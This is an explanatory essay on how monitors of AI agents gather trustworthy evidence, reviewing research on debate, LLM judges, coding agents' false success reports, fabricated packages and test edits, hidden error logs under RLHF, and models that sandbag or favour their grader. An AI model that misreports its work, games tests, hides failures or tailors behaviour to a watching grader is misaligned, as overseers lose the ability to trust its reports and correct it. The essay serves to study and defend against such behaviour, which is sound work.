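Naming the evidence can help even when the agent already knows everything and the monitor has little time to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one. Suppose a patch has a score between 0 and 1 for bookings and another for reminders, with every pair of scores equally likely. The monitor wants to accept the patch if the scores add up to at least 1. The agent knows both scores and always wants the patch accepted.

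If the monitor ignores the agent and checks the booking score, its best policy is to accept when that score is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. Asking the agent for both scores and checking one at random does no better. But if the monitor tells the agent to name one score of at least 2/3 and then checks that score, its error rate falls to one in six.

The bar is above 1/2 because the agent chooses which score to offer. A bar of 1/2 would never reject a good patch, but it would accept every bad patch with at least one score above 1/2, and the monitor would again be wrong a quarter of the time. With a bar of 2/3, the monitor rejects some good patches and accepts some bad ones, but it makes fewer mistakes overall.

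Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can get the chance of a wrong decision below one in six here. They compare a patch that deserves acceptance with two bad patches, one with the same booking score and one with the same reminder score. An agent with either bad patch can say anything the agent with the good patch can say. If the monitor accepts after checking bookings, it can't tell the good patch from the bad one with the same booking score, and likewise for reminders. So for any such trio, the three probabilities of a wrong decision must add up to at least 1.

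Random checks help in some other problems. Suppose a patch has three parts, each equally likely to work or not, and the monitor wants to accept it if at least two work. If the monitor asks the agent to name two working parts and checks one of them at random, it will be wrong 3/16 of the time (about 19%), compared with 25% for the best rule without randomness. The agent can't prepare for a random check by making only the inspected part work.

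The monitor doesn't need to commit to the best rule in advance. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the speaker can respond optimally to the rule in a way that leaves the listener still wanting to follow it after hearing the speaker's claim. Announcing the rule is useful in practice because the agent then knows which evidence to offer. This assumes that the agent knows the facts. An agent that never opened the reminder code can name the booking score, but it can't know whether the reminders would have been a better choice.

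### Adding a party that wants the opposite

A monitor that doesn't know what evidence to ask for could enlist a second party to look for evidence on the other side. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences may not need competition between parties to get all the relevant information, since unraveling can lead even a single party to disclose it. For a less capable decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

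Opposition helps because one party often wants to reveal what the other wants to hide. On the booking site, a critic whose only goal was to get the patch rejected would have a strong reason to run the reminder tests, even if the monitor didn't know they existed.

In the flaky booking test, the monitor learned almost nothing from one pass that the agent picked from ten runs. If a critic also runs the test ten times and shows one failure if it gets any, the monitor learns as much as if the agent had to show its worst run. If the critic shows no failure, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the program is sound. The critic's selection is as biased as the agent's, but together they show the monitor both the best and the worst results.

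But a monitor that reads "no problems found" again needs to know whether the critic looked for problems, and how hard. If there is an even chance that the critic never ran the test, that report raises the probability that the program is sound only from 50% to 62%.

### Debate and the single adviser

AI researchers have tested debate, a form of opposition in which two models argue for different answers and a less capable or less informed judge chooses between them. They usually compare it with a setup in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

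Two experiments from 2024 gave debate its early support. In one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that the judges could see were genuine. After a debate, model judges answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. This setup comes close to the economists' premise that a party may withhold evidence but can't invent it.

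Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them when the researchers chose at random whether the adviser would argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and gave mixed results otherwise. The disclosure models would suggest this pattern, since opposition is most useful when the parties have facts that the judge doesn't. A monitor of an AI agent usually lacks facts that the agent has. But a debater in the story experiments already had the whole text, whereas a critic on the booking site would first have to find the right file and run a slow test.

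### When both parties miss the same thing

Giving the agent and the critic opposed interests helps little if neither has the relevant fact. If the critic also skips the reminder tests because they take forty minutes, the monitor hears two opposing arguments about time conversion and bookings, and nothing about reminders. Having a critic may even make the monitor more confident that someone has covered everything.

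The critic's value therefore depends on how often it finds faults that the agent missed, which can be very different from how often it finds faults in general. Suppose the agent and the critic each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the critic is a copy of the same model, it might miss 80% of the faults that the agent missed, and then 16% get past both. A monitor has to test the critic on faults that the agent overlooked, or use a critic that searches in a different way, because the critic's overall success rate doesn't show how many of those faults it would catch.

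The agent and the critic can also share an interest. If a developer rewards both when the job closes quickly, neither gains by raising a problem that would take another day to fix. They may still appear to be in a lively dispute because they disagree about small matters. The monitor should ask what each would gain from revealing a serious fault, which it can't infer from an instruction to argue against the patch.

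A critic with truly opposite interests creates a different problem. In the flaky test example, it could show a genuine failure for 40% of sound programs. If the monitor rejected a patch whenever the critic produced a failure, it would discard much sound work. The monitor has to weigh the evidence from both sides, which takes some skill.

### Judges that overlook their own list

That skill can be missing even when the judge has all the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked language models to judge whether evidence that human annotators had gathered supported a factual claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. Xu uses the title phrase for cases in which the benchmark's answer is "conflicting" but the judge picks a side.

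One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence included a general refutation for healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models classified the claim as refuted by the evidence, with an average confidence of 96%.

On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, this panel picked a side 18.7% of the time. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time. The prompt told them not to reduce a mixed case to one side and gave three worked examples. When Xu only named and briefly explained the four possible answers, the four models' rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

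The judges had often listed conflicting evidence before wrongly picking a side. In one version of the experiment, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with access to that list. When the model wrongly picked a side, its list included evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b, and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. The typical list had two opposing items.

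Xu also asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence had two sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had originally picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The other two models failed a check on whether this question measured recognition reliably. The results are evidence against the idea that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 couldn't recognize the conflict, though they don't prove that either model was aware of it when giving its original verdict.

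Asking for a list before the verdict reduced the error for three of the four models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 unjustified rulings on conflicting claims but added 11 false reports of conflict on 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without adding false reports of conflict.

Confidence is a poor warning sign. The panel averaged 90% confidence when it wrongly picked a side and 93% when it picked one correctly. The judges' individual votes were more useful, because in 13 of 27 errors one judge had declined to pick a side and the other two had outvoted it. If the panel had answered "conflicting" whenever any member did, its error rate on conflicting claims would have fallen from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims would have dropped from 78% to 67%.

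The error's true rate is uncertain because the measured rates depend on the benchmark's labels. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should keep the "conflicting" label and the other thought two should, but they didn't agree on any of them. Some of the judges' rulings may therefore have been reasonable. In software, too, evidence on both sides doesn't always call for a neutral verdict. If the reminder tests reveal a real fault, the patch is unacceptable even if a hundred other tests pass.

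The judges also picked sides when evidence was missing. On 35 claims for which the benchmark's answer was "insufficient", GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 8.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 20.0% and gpt-oss-120b 28.6%. The sample is small, but the error matters because a monitor can't infer anything from a missing result unless it treats the result as missing. A developer can rely less on the judge by listing the results a patch must include and having an ordinary program check that each one is there. On the booking site, that program would stop the patch because the reminder result was missing, before any model read the agent's report.

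## How often agents misreport their own work

A program that looks for the reminder results can stop the booking patch when they are missing, but it can't tell whether the agent's report is true. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports by coding agents from real development work and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records of the run contradicted or did not support.

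### Sampling ordinary reports

The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public software projects. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and looked for one complete report in each. They found no report in 33 sessions, judged 16 reports to be outside the study's scope and could not settle the status of another 16, which left 435 reports.

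One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the labels. A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported its full scope, under the right conditions and for the right version of the work. The authors labeled a claim unfaithful only if they had evidence against it or it made a specific assertion that went beyond the records. A missing test was not enough by itself. By this rule, "the tests pass" in the booking agent's report would probably be unfaithful, because the trajectory shows that the agent ran only two of the three groups of tests.

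Of the affected reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The true share in this sample could be higher than 37%, because claims with missing evidence were left unresolved. The share could also differ elsewhere, because developers who publish their sessions are early adopters, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no logs.

Rates from other studies aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. This figure leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even though complaints of all kinds became rarer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*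 (Advani, 2026) looked only at failed runs. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in some customer-service tasks, but in 3% of failures in telecom tasks where the customer also had to act.

### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues used a second sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They started with 1,221 passages that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. This left 339 claims they could classify.

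| Category | Share of claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four, for a total of ten |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A proposed change already included the agent's fix | The project had merged that change over an hour before the agent wrote the fix |
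| Overstated task success | 69.3% | With a higher search limit, the user would see all the serious security findings | The page still requested only 100 results |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A tool does not print its closing message in trial mode | The user had trial-mode output that contained the message |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The shares cover only errors that a user caught and an agent conceded, so they can't be applied to the random sample. A user soon notices that a program still crashes, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong reason for a repair.

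In the largest category, the agent has usually done something real but claimed a broader outcome than its action establishes. For example, the agent's claim about the failed database fix described earlier would be true only if the program reached the new code, the code ran its database commands, and those commands created the tables in time. The edit established only that the code was present, and the code discarded every command.

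Yang and colleagues divide overstated success into three kinds. In 110 claims, the agent called the work complete although a required part was missing. In 71, it said the code would work under a condition that the code didn't handle. In the remaining 56, which include the database fix, the agent treated an edit or a narrow check as proof that something worked. In another of these cases, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

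These errors are hard for a monitor to spot because the work shows all the signs of being done well. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

### Checking claims against the trajectory

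Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the trajectory. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from the random sample.

This measure combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful (90.93%), and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags (86.98%). F1 is their harmonic mean:

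F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

That gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims, and the same calculation gives 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

The published scores imply that 484 of the claims, about a fifth, were unfaithful. The detector caught 421 of them and wrongly flagged 42 faithful claims. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 289 and wrongly flagged 78. Yang and colleagues caution that their labels and their detector may share some errors.

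Model judges did much worse in Advani's study of false success. No combination of the five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to trust confident closing language. Judges in the other study may have done better partly because they compared each claim with the records, but the two studies also used different tasks, models and measures.

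FaithDetector assumes the trajectory is accurate. If someone altered the log or the harness left out a command, a false claim that agrees with the log will pass. The detector also checks only the claims in the report. If the booking agent had written "the conversion and booking tests pass", the claim would have been faithful even though the reminders were wrong.

### Progress reports during a run

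Some harnesses use the agent's own messages to decide whether a run continues, so errors in those messages matter even before the final report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such messages in a benchmark where agents help simulated telecom customers. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, indicating that it was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the environment's state.

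Four of eleven models usually left the tag out. Among the others, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable tag at least 90% of the time before acting and about 88% of the time after completion, but only 6% to 12% of the time mid-task. The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were right 74% to 100% of the time mid-task, but only 48% to 64% of the time after completion. GPT-6 Astra's results are from after the researchers removed some extra formatting from its replies.

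Most of these errors understated the agent's progress. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed. All of the newer models' wrong tags after completion also named an earlier stage.

Agents could also be led to overstate their progress. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang, Wang and Wu took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to being done. The researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over, but a harness that stopped when it received the tag would still have left the task unfinished.

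### Passing tests that mean nothing

An agent can also manufacture the evidence that its report relies on. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) studied agents that install whatever a program needs to run. Matter built projects that required a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, such as one on a company server it couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests, so every pass was a fabrication.

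With an existing system called SetupX, the agent fabricated in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs when its instructions contained one. Matter then built a simpler agent to compare other safeguards, with 16 runs for each model and condition:

| Safeguard | Fabricated runs, Qwen3.5-Plus | Fabricated runs, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
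| The tool and a general policy against gaming the checks | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that also bans replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| The tool, a ban in the agent's main instructions, and a run that ends when the agent reports a problem | 0 | 0 |

The agents still set up a normal project in every run, so the safeguards did not make them give up on feasible work. But the strongest combination of safeguards did not transfer easily to Repo2Run, another existing system. Agents there still fabricated in 13 of 16 runs after Matter added the safeguards and adapted the system's tools. They stopped only when Matter also replaced the original prompt and removed a repeated reminder to make the tests pass. The study is small, with two models and two impossible projects in its main comparison.

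These numbers measure fabricated evidence, not false reports. Matter graded the final state of the software, so they may include agents that built a fake package and said so. Still, SetupX and Repo2Run marked most of the fabricated runs as successes. A monitor that ignored the agent's statements and relied on the test output would have made the same mistake, because the output was genuine.

### Whether agents mean to mislead

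Yang and colleagues label a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond the records, regardless of the agent's intent. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception, has stricter criteria. The truth must be verifiable, the agent must have received it, and the report must conflict with it on an important point in a way that could mislead the reader in their next decision. The judge must also rule out ordinary error, tool failure and honest disclosure. Nobody has applied that test to the 162 reports, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often agents lied.

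Many false reports are probably sincere. An agent that wanted to look good would have little reason to understate its progress, as the telecom agents did. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools in 2,100 runs. Agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38% of runs when a tool returned incomplete data, compared with 15% when the system denied them access. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. Telling agents never to invent values cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but did not help with incomplete data, where an agent may not notice the problem.

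In other cases, the agent had the information it needed to report accurately. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes logs in which a search for a drug dose returned nothing and the agent then gave a confident answer. In *AgentDecept* (2026), an agent asked to clean up a mailbox ran out of its query allowance and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. One of Matter's agents twice mentioned the rule against replacement packages and then wrote one anyway, with the comment "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

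An agent can leave out information it has without deciding to hide it. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, an agent had sent a broad query and never received the results, and the model had to answer a question that only those results could settle. When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data were missing, its answer was yes every time, but its ordinary answers didn't mention the gap in 73 of 100 cases. The experiment can't show whether the model recognized the gap while writing those ordinary answers.

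Agents may also disclose a shortcut only when somebody asks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude models programming tasks with faulty tests that no correct solution could pass. In 55 runs, the agent passed by adding a special case to fit the faulty test. When asked for a final report, it disclosed the special case every time. Without being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text. The disclosures are evidence against a settled plan to conceal the shortcut, although the agent was asked only after it had passed, when it had nothing to lose by admitting the shortcut.

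A monitor can therefore learn from these rates how often a report would mislead it, but not why. Training that rewards favorable reports could produce the same pattern in an agent that has no plan to deceive.

### Asking for evidence with each claim

Yang and colleagues propose that agents attach evidence to their claims. An agent claiming that something works would state which version it checked, under what conditions, which record supports the claim and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent ran a code checker, kept only a line showing that the checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." If the agent had included that line next to its claim, a reader could have seen that the line did not rule out errors. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

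*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on tool results that contained no usable answer. The model invented or repeated a bad value, or gave a false reason for declining, in 14.10% of cases. The rate fell to 0.87% when one added sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed.

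Rocchia also had the model fill in a longer form after its answer, with a section for unresolved matters. In about 70 of 100 cases, the model wrote there that nothing remained open, although the query was still pending. It mentioned the missing results in the form in all 30 cases where its answer did and in none of the 70 where its answer left them out, so the form gave readers no additional warning. Adding the instruction "Be honest in your response" helped more, reducing omissions from 73 to 9, but most of the answers still used the outdated figures with a caveat.

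The short flag may have worked because it came first, or because it concerned one tool call with a clear outcome. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which.

Attached evidence works best against the most common error, in which an agent reports a real action as a broader outcome, because the reader can compare the action with the reported outcome. It helps less when the agent produced the evidence itself. Matter's agents could have attached real test output, and one agent in *AgentDecept* invented tool outputs and reference numbers for a product return.

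Checking the evidence for each claim also can't reveal a claim the agent should have made but didn't. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking the evidence behind agent evaluations, therefore requires a sufficient record for each claim and a set of expected records fixed in advance, so that omissions are visible.

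## What agents learn when they are trained on evidence they can shape

A monitor that accepts a misleading report usually lets through one piece of bad work. The damage can spread much further when developers train the agent on the monitor's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a monitor called the grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

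Suppose the agent on the booking site mentions the untested reminders in 95% of its reports and omits them from the rest. The grader approves 60% of the reports that mention them and 90% of those that don't. If each kind of report becomes more common in proportion to its approval rate, every round of training multiplies the odds of an omission by 1.5. After ten rounds the agent omits the reminders from 75% of its reports, and after twenty rounds from more than 99%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also reinforce whatever raises the score, including changes to what the grader sees.

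### True and apparent returns

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts and the model learns from their choices. An attempt passes through a sequence of states, s, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second installation failed". Its true return, G(s), is the total value of those states to the person giving feedback.

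The person doesn't see the states, only observations, o, such as the lines of a log. They form a belief about which sequences could have produced the log, and rate the attempt by its average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here B(s′ | o) is the probability the person assigns to sequence s′ after seeing o. Ordinary RLHF assumes the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF therefore learns the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, and favors the agent whose attempts look best on average.

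The person can be wrong about an attempt in two directions:

- The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't.
- The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't.

### An agent that hides error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on such cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth another 10, but a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can let errors appear in the log or suppress them, which hides a failure. A hidden failure leaves the person 1 point worse off than a visible one.

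A log that shows only the drivers has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. If the person considers these equally likely, they rate the log at −2.

| What happens | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
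| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

If the CUDA installation works half the time, an agent that logs its errors has a true and an apparent average return of 3.5. An agent that hides them has a true average of 3.0 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training favors hiding. The agent would do better by logging errors only if the person were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this task, their behavior switched exactly where the calculation predicts.

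But the person can also be too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the person would rate the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors logged has an average return of −2.5, which the person rates correctly. Training therefore leads the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because logging the errors shows the person that it isn't hiding a failure.

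### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The agent's attempts have a higher apparent return than a reference agent's, and the person overestimates them by more. The second failure is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the person's underestimation but gets a lower true return than the reference agent. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour with an advisor detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

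The theorem compares the agent with the best true return to the agent with the best apparent return. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the agent with the best apparent return must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the agent with the best true return.

In the proof, overestimation (E⁺) minus underestimation (E⁻) equals the apparent return minus the true return for any attempt. The agent that training selects looks better than the truly best agent but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected agent. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

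The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the agent with the highest apparent return. It also assumes that the person chooses the better-looking attempt more reliably when the apparent difference is larger. It assumes nothing about the person's beliefs. In this model, observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can't tell the person that the work went well. Real agents write reports, which gives them another way to affect the score.

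One agent can have both faults. In a second example, the log records only errors, so a log with no error may mean that an optional package installed successfully. The package is worth 5 points, a failed installation loses 1, and the installation works half the time, so trying it is worth 2 points on average. But if the person is 90% sure that a log with no error means success, an agent that skips the installation appears to have earned 4.5 points. Training then teaches the agent to skip it. A grader that assumes unmentioned reminders are fine gives the booking agent the same incentive.

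### When a helpful assistant hides something

An agent may also restrict what a person sees to help them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants, though each may know things the other doesn't.

Such an assistant often reveals more. In one example, it installs software on a machine whose logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment that is worth 1 point if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run it, which earns 0 points. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gains half a point on average.

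In another example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software, but the person doesn't. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If only one of four versions is compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list succeeds 25% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant removes the other three.

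Emmons and colleagues call this observation interference: the assistant chooses an action that tells the person less, although another action would have had the same effect on the world and told them more. They also found two other reasons for it:

- The assistant may want to learn what the person prefers. It could make two similar computers look like a choice between different types, watch which one the person picks, and use the answer in later decisions.
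- The person may make more mistakes with more detail. In one example, a summary shows which of two options is better, while the full manual also shows by how much. For a person who errs more often when the options seem close, the summary gives an average result of 3.93 points and the manual 3.86.

A rule against all interference would therefore forbid some useful help. But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant that can send unlimited messages doesn't need to interfere to share what it knows. It could show the full list of versions and mark the incompatible ones. If the person can also tell the assistant what they prefer, the assistant doesn't need to set up a false choice. These proofs assume that sending messages takes no time or effort and that the person understands them. In practice, a short list can be more useful than a long one with notes.

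A more workable rule would let an agent filter what it presents, as long as it states how it filtered and leaves the complete record where a monitor can read it. The agent should state the filter because a person who knows that the assistant removed every incompatible version learns more from the short list than from the full one. The agent should not be allowed to delete or falsify the record. The case for letting an assistant interfere with evidence depends on it sharing the person's goals, and monitors exist largely because nobody can be sure that it does.

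### Sensors and what the model knows

Researchers worried about agents that corrupt measurements well before today's coding agents. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault with cameras. The system could keep the diamond safe, or let it disappear while the cameras went on showing it. A person who rewards good footage would reward both outcomes. The system may know which one happened, so the problem is training it to report what it knows rather than what a person would conclude from the footage. This is hard because the two reports are the same whenever the footage is accurate.

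*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger and colleagues, turned this into a test for language models. Each case includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. A detector has to decide whether good measurements reflect a good outcome or result from tampering. The paper recommends better benchmarks and detection techniques, as well as experiments that train an agent and measure its success directly.

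*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that Anthropic published on its own models. A monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. These methods can reveal that a model is aware of a grader, but they don't establish whether the evidence it gives its overseers is accurate.

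### Models that side with their grader

An agent can learn to hide errors without knowing that a grader exists, because training reinforces the habit either way. An agent that does think about its grader can also work out what an unfamiliar grader is likely to accept. In one case that Højmark and colleagues review, an Anthropic model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

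Written reasoning like this is useful evidence, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, behavior alone can't show whether the model is doing this either. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. If both copies use the style that their own documents say graders prefer, they are responding to what they believe the grader rewards. The documents have to give both preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

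The researchers first tried this on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one the developer. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

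In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
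|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested the model only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more honest. The gap between the two conditions also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

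The evidence is limited because these versions aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and because grader-following clearly increased on only two of the four main coding evaluations, with mixed results on the other two. Later versions might also have followed the grader more because they had absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the change. As further support, training models specifically to cheat on tests raised their average shift toward the grader for one coding style, from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

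### A simulator that praised its own output

A model can also raise its score by adding text that affects the grader's judgment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates agents' environments by predicting what a real terminal, website or other tool would return for a given command. Developers can then train agents without running the real tools.

During reinforcement learning, another language model graded each of the simulator's predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the grader's instructions. Both habits raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

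The Qwen team made three changes. Ordinary programs checked some predictions and supplied a tenth of the reward, and self-praise couldn't affect that tenth. The team told the grader to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so self-praise earned nothing in those cases. The team also separated the prediction from the simulator's reasoning and showed the grader only the prediction.

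Training had taught the simulator to write favorable comments into its predictions, which take the form of tool output. Monitors tend to trust tool output more than an agent's own statements. This case differs from an agent misreporting a test, because the simulator wasn't collecting evidence about work it had done.

### What a better grader can fix

Developers might hope to solve these problems with a more capable grader. Whether that would work depends on where the grader's error comes from, which the following equation separates into two parts:

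score − true value = (score − best estimate from what the grader saw) + (best estimate − true value)

The first part is poor judgment, which a better grader can reduce. The second comes from missing observations, and a grader limited to the same evidence can't remove it.

The simulator's self-praise worked mainly because the grader judged poorly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* defines its five criteria by comparison with the real tool's output, so the grader probably had the evidence to recognize the praise as irrelevant. In another trial, the team gave a grader the real output and asked which of two predictions was closer. Even with that evidence, the grader's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently, and training progressed slowly.

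In the CUDA example, training turns an error caused by missing evidence into an error of judgment. Suppose that before training, half of all silent logs hide a failure. For a person who believes this, the best estimate for a silent log is −2. That rating is 3 points too high for each hidden failure and 3 points too low for each agent that honestly stopped, but the person can't tell the two apart without a fuller log. Training then teaches the agent to hide its failures, until every silent log hides one. The best estimate is now −5, so if the person still gives −2, the 3-point error is one of judgment.

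A person who noticed the change could correct their rating. Lang and colleagues prove that someone who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would give it ratings that are correct on average, whatever they observed. But this requires knowing how often the agent hides failures, which is what the person was trying to find out.

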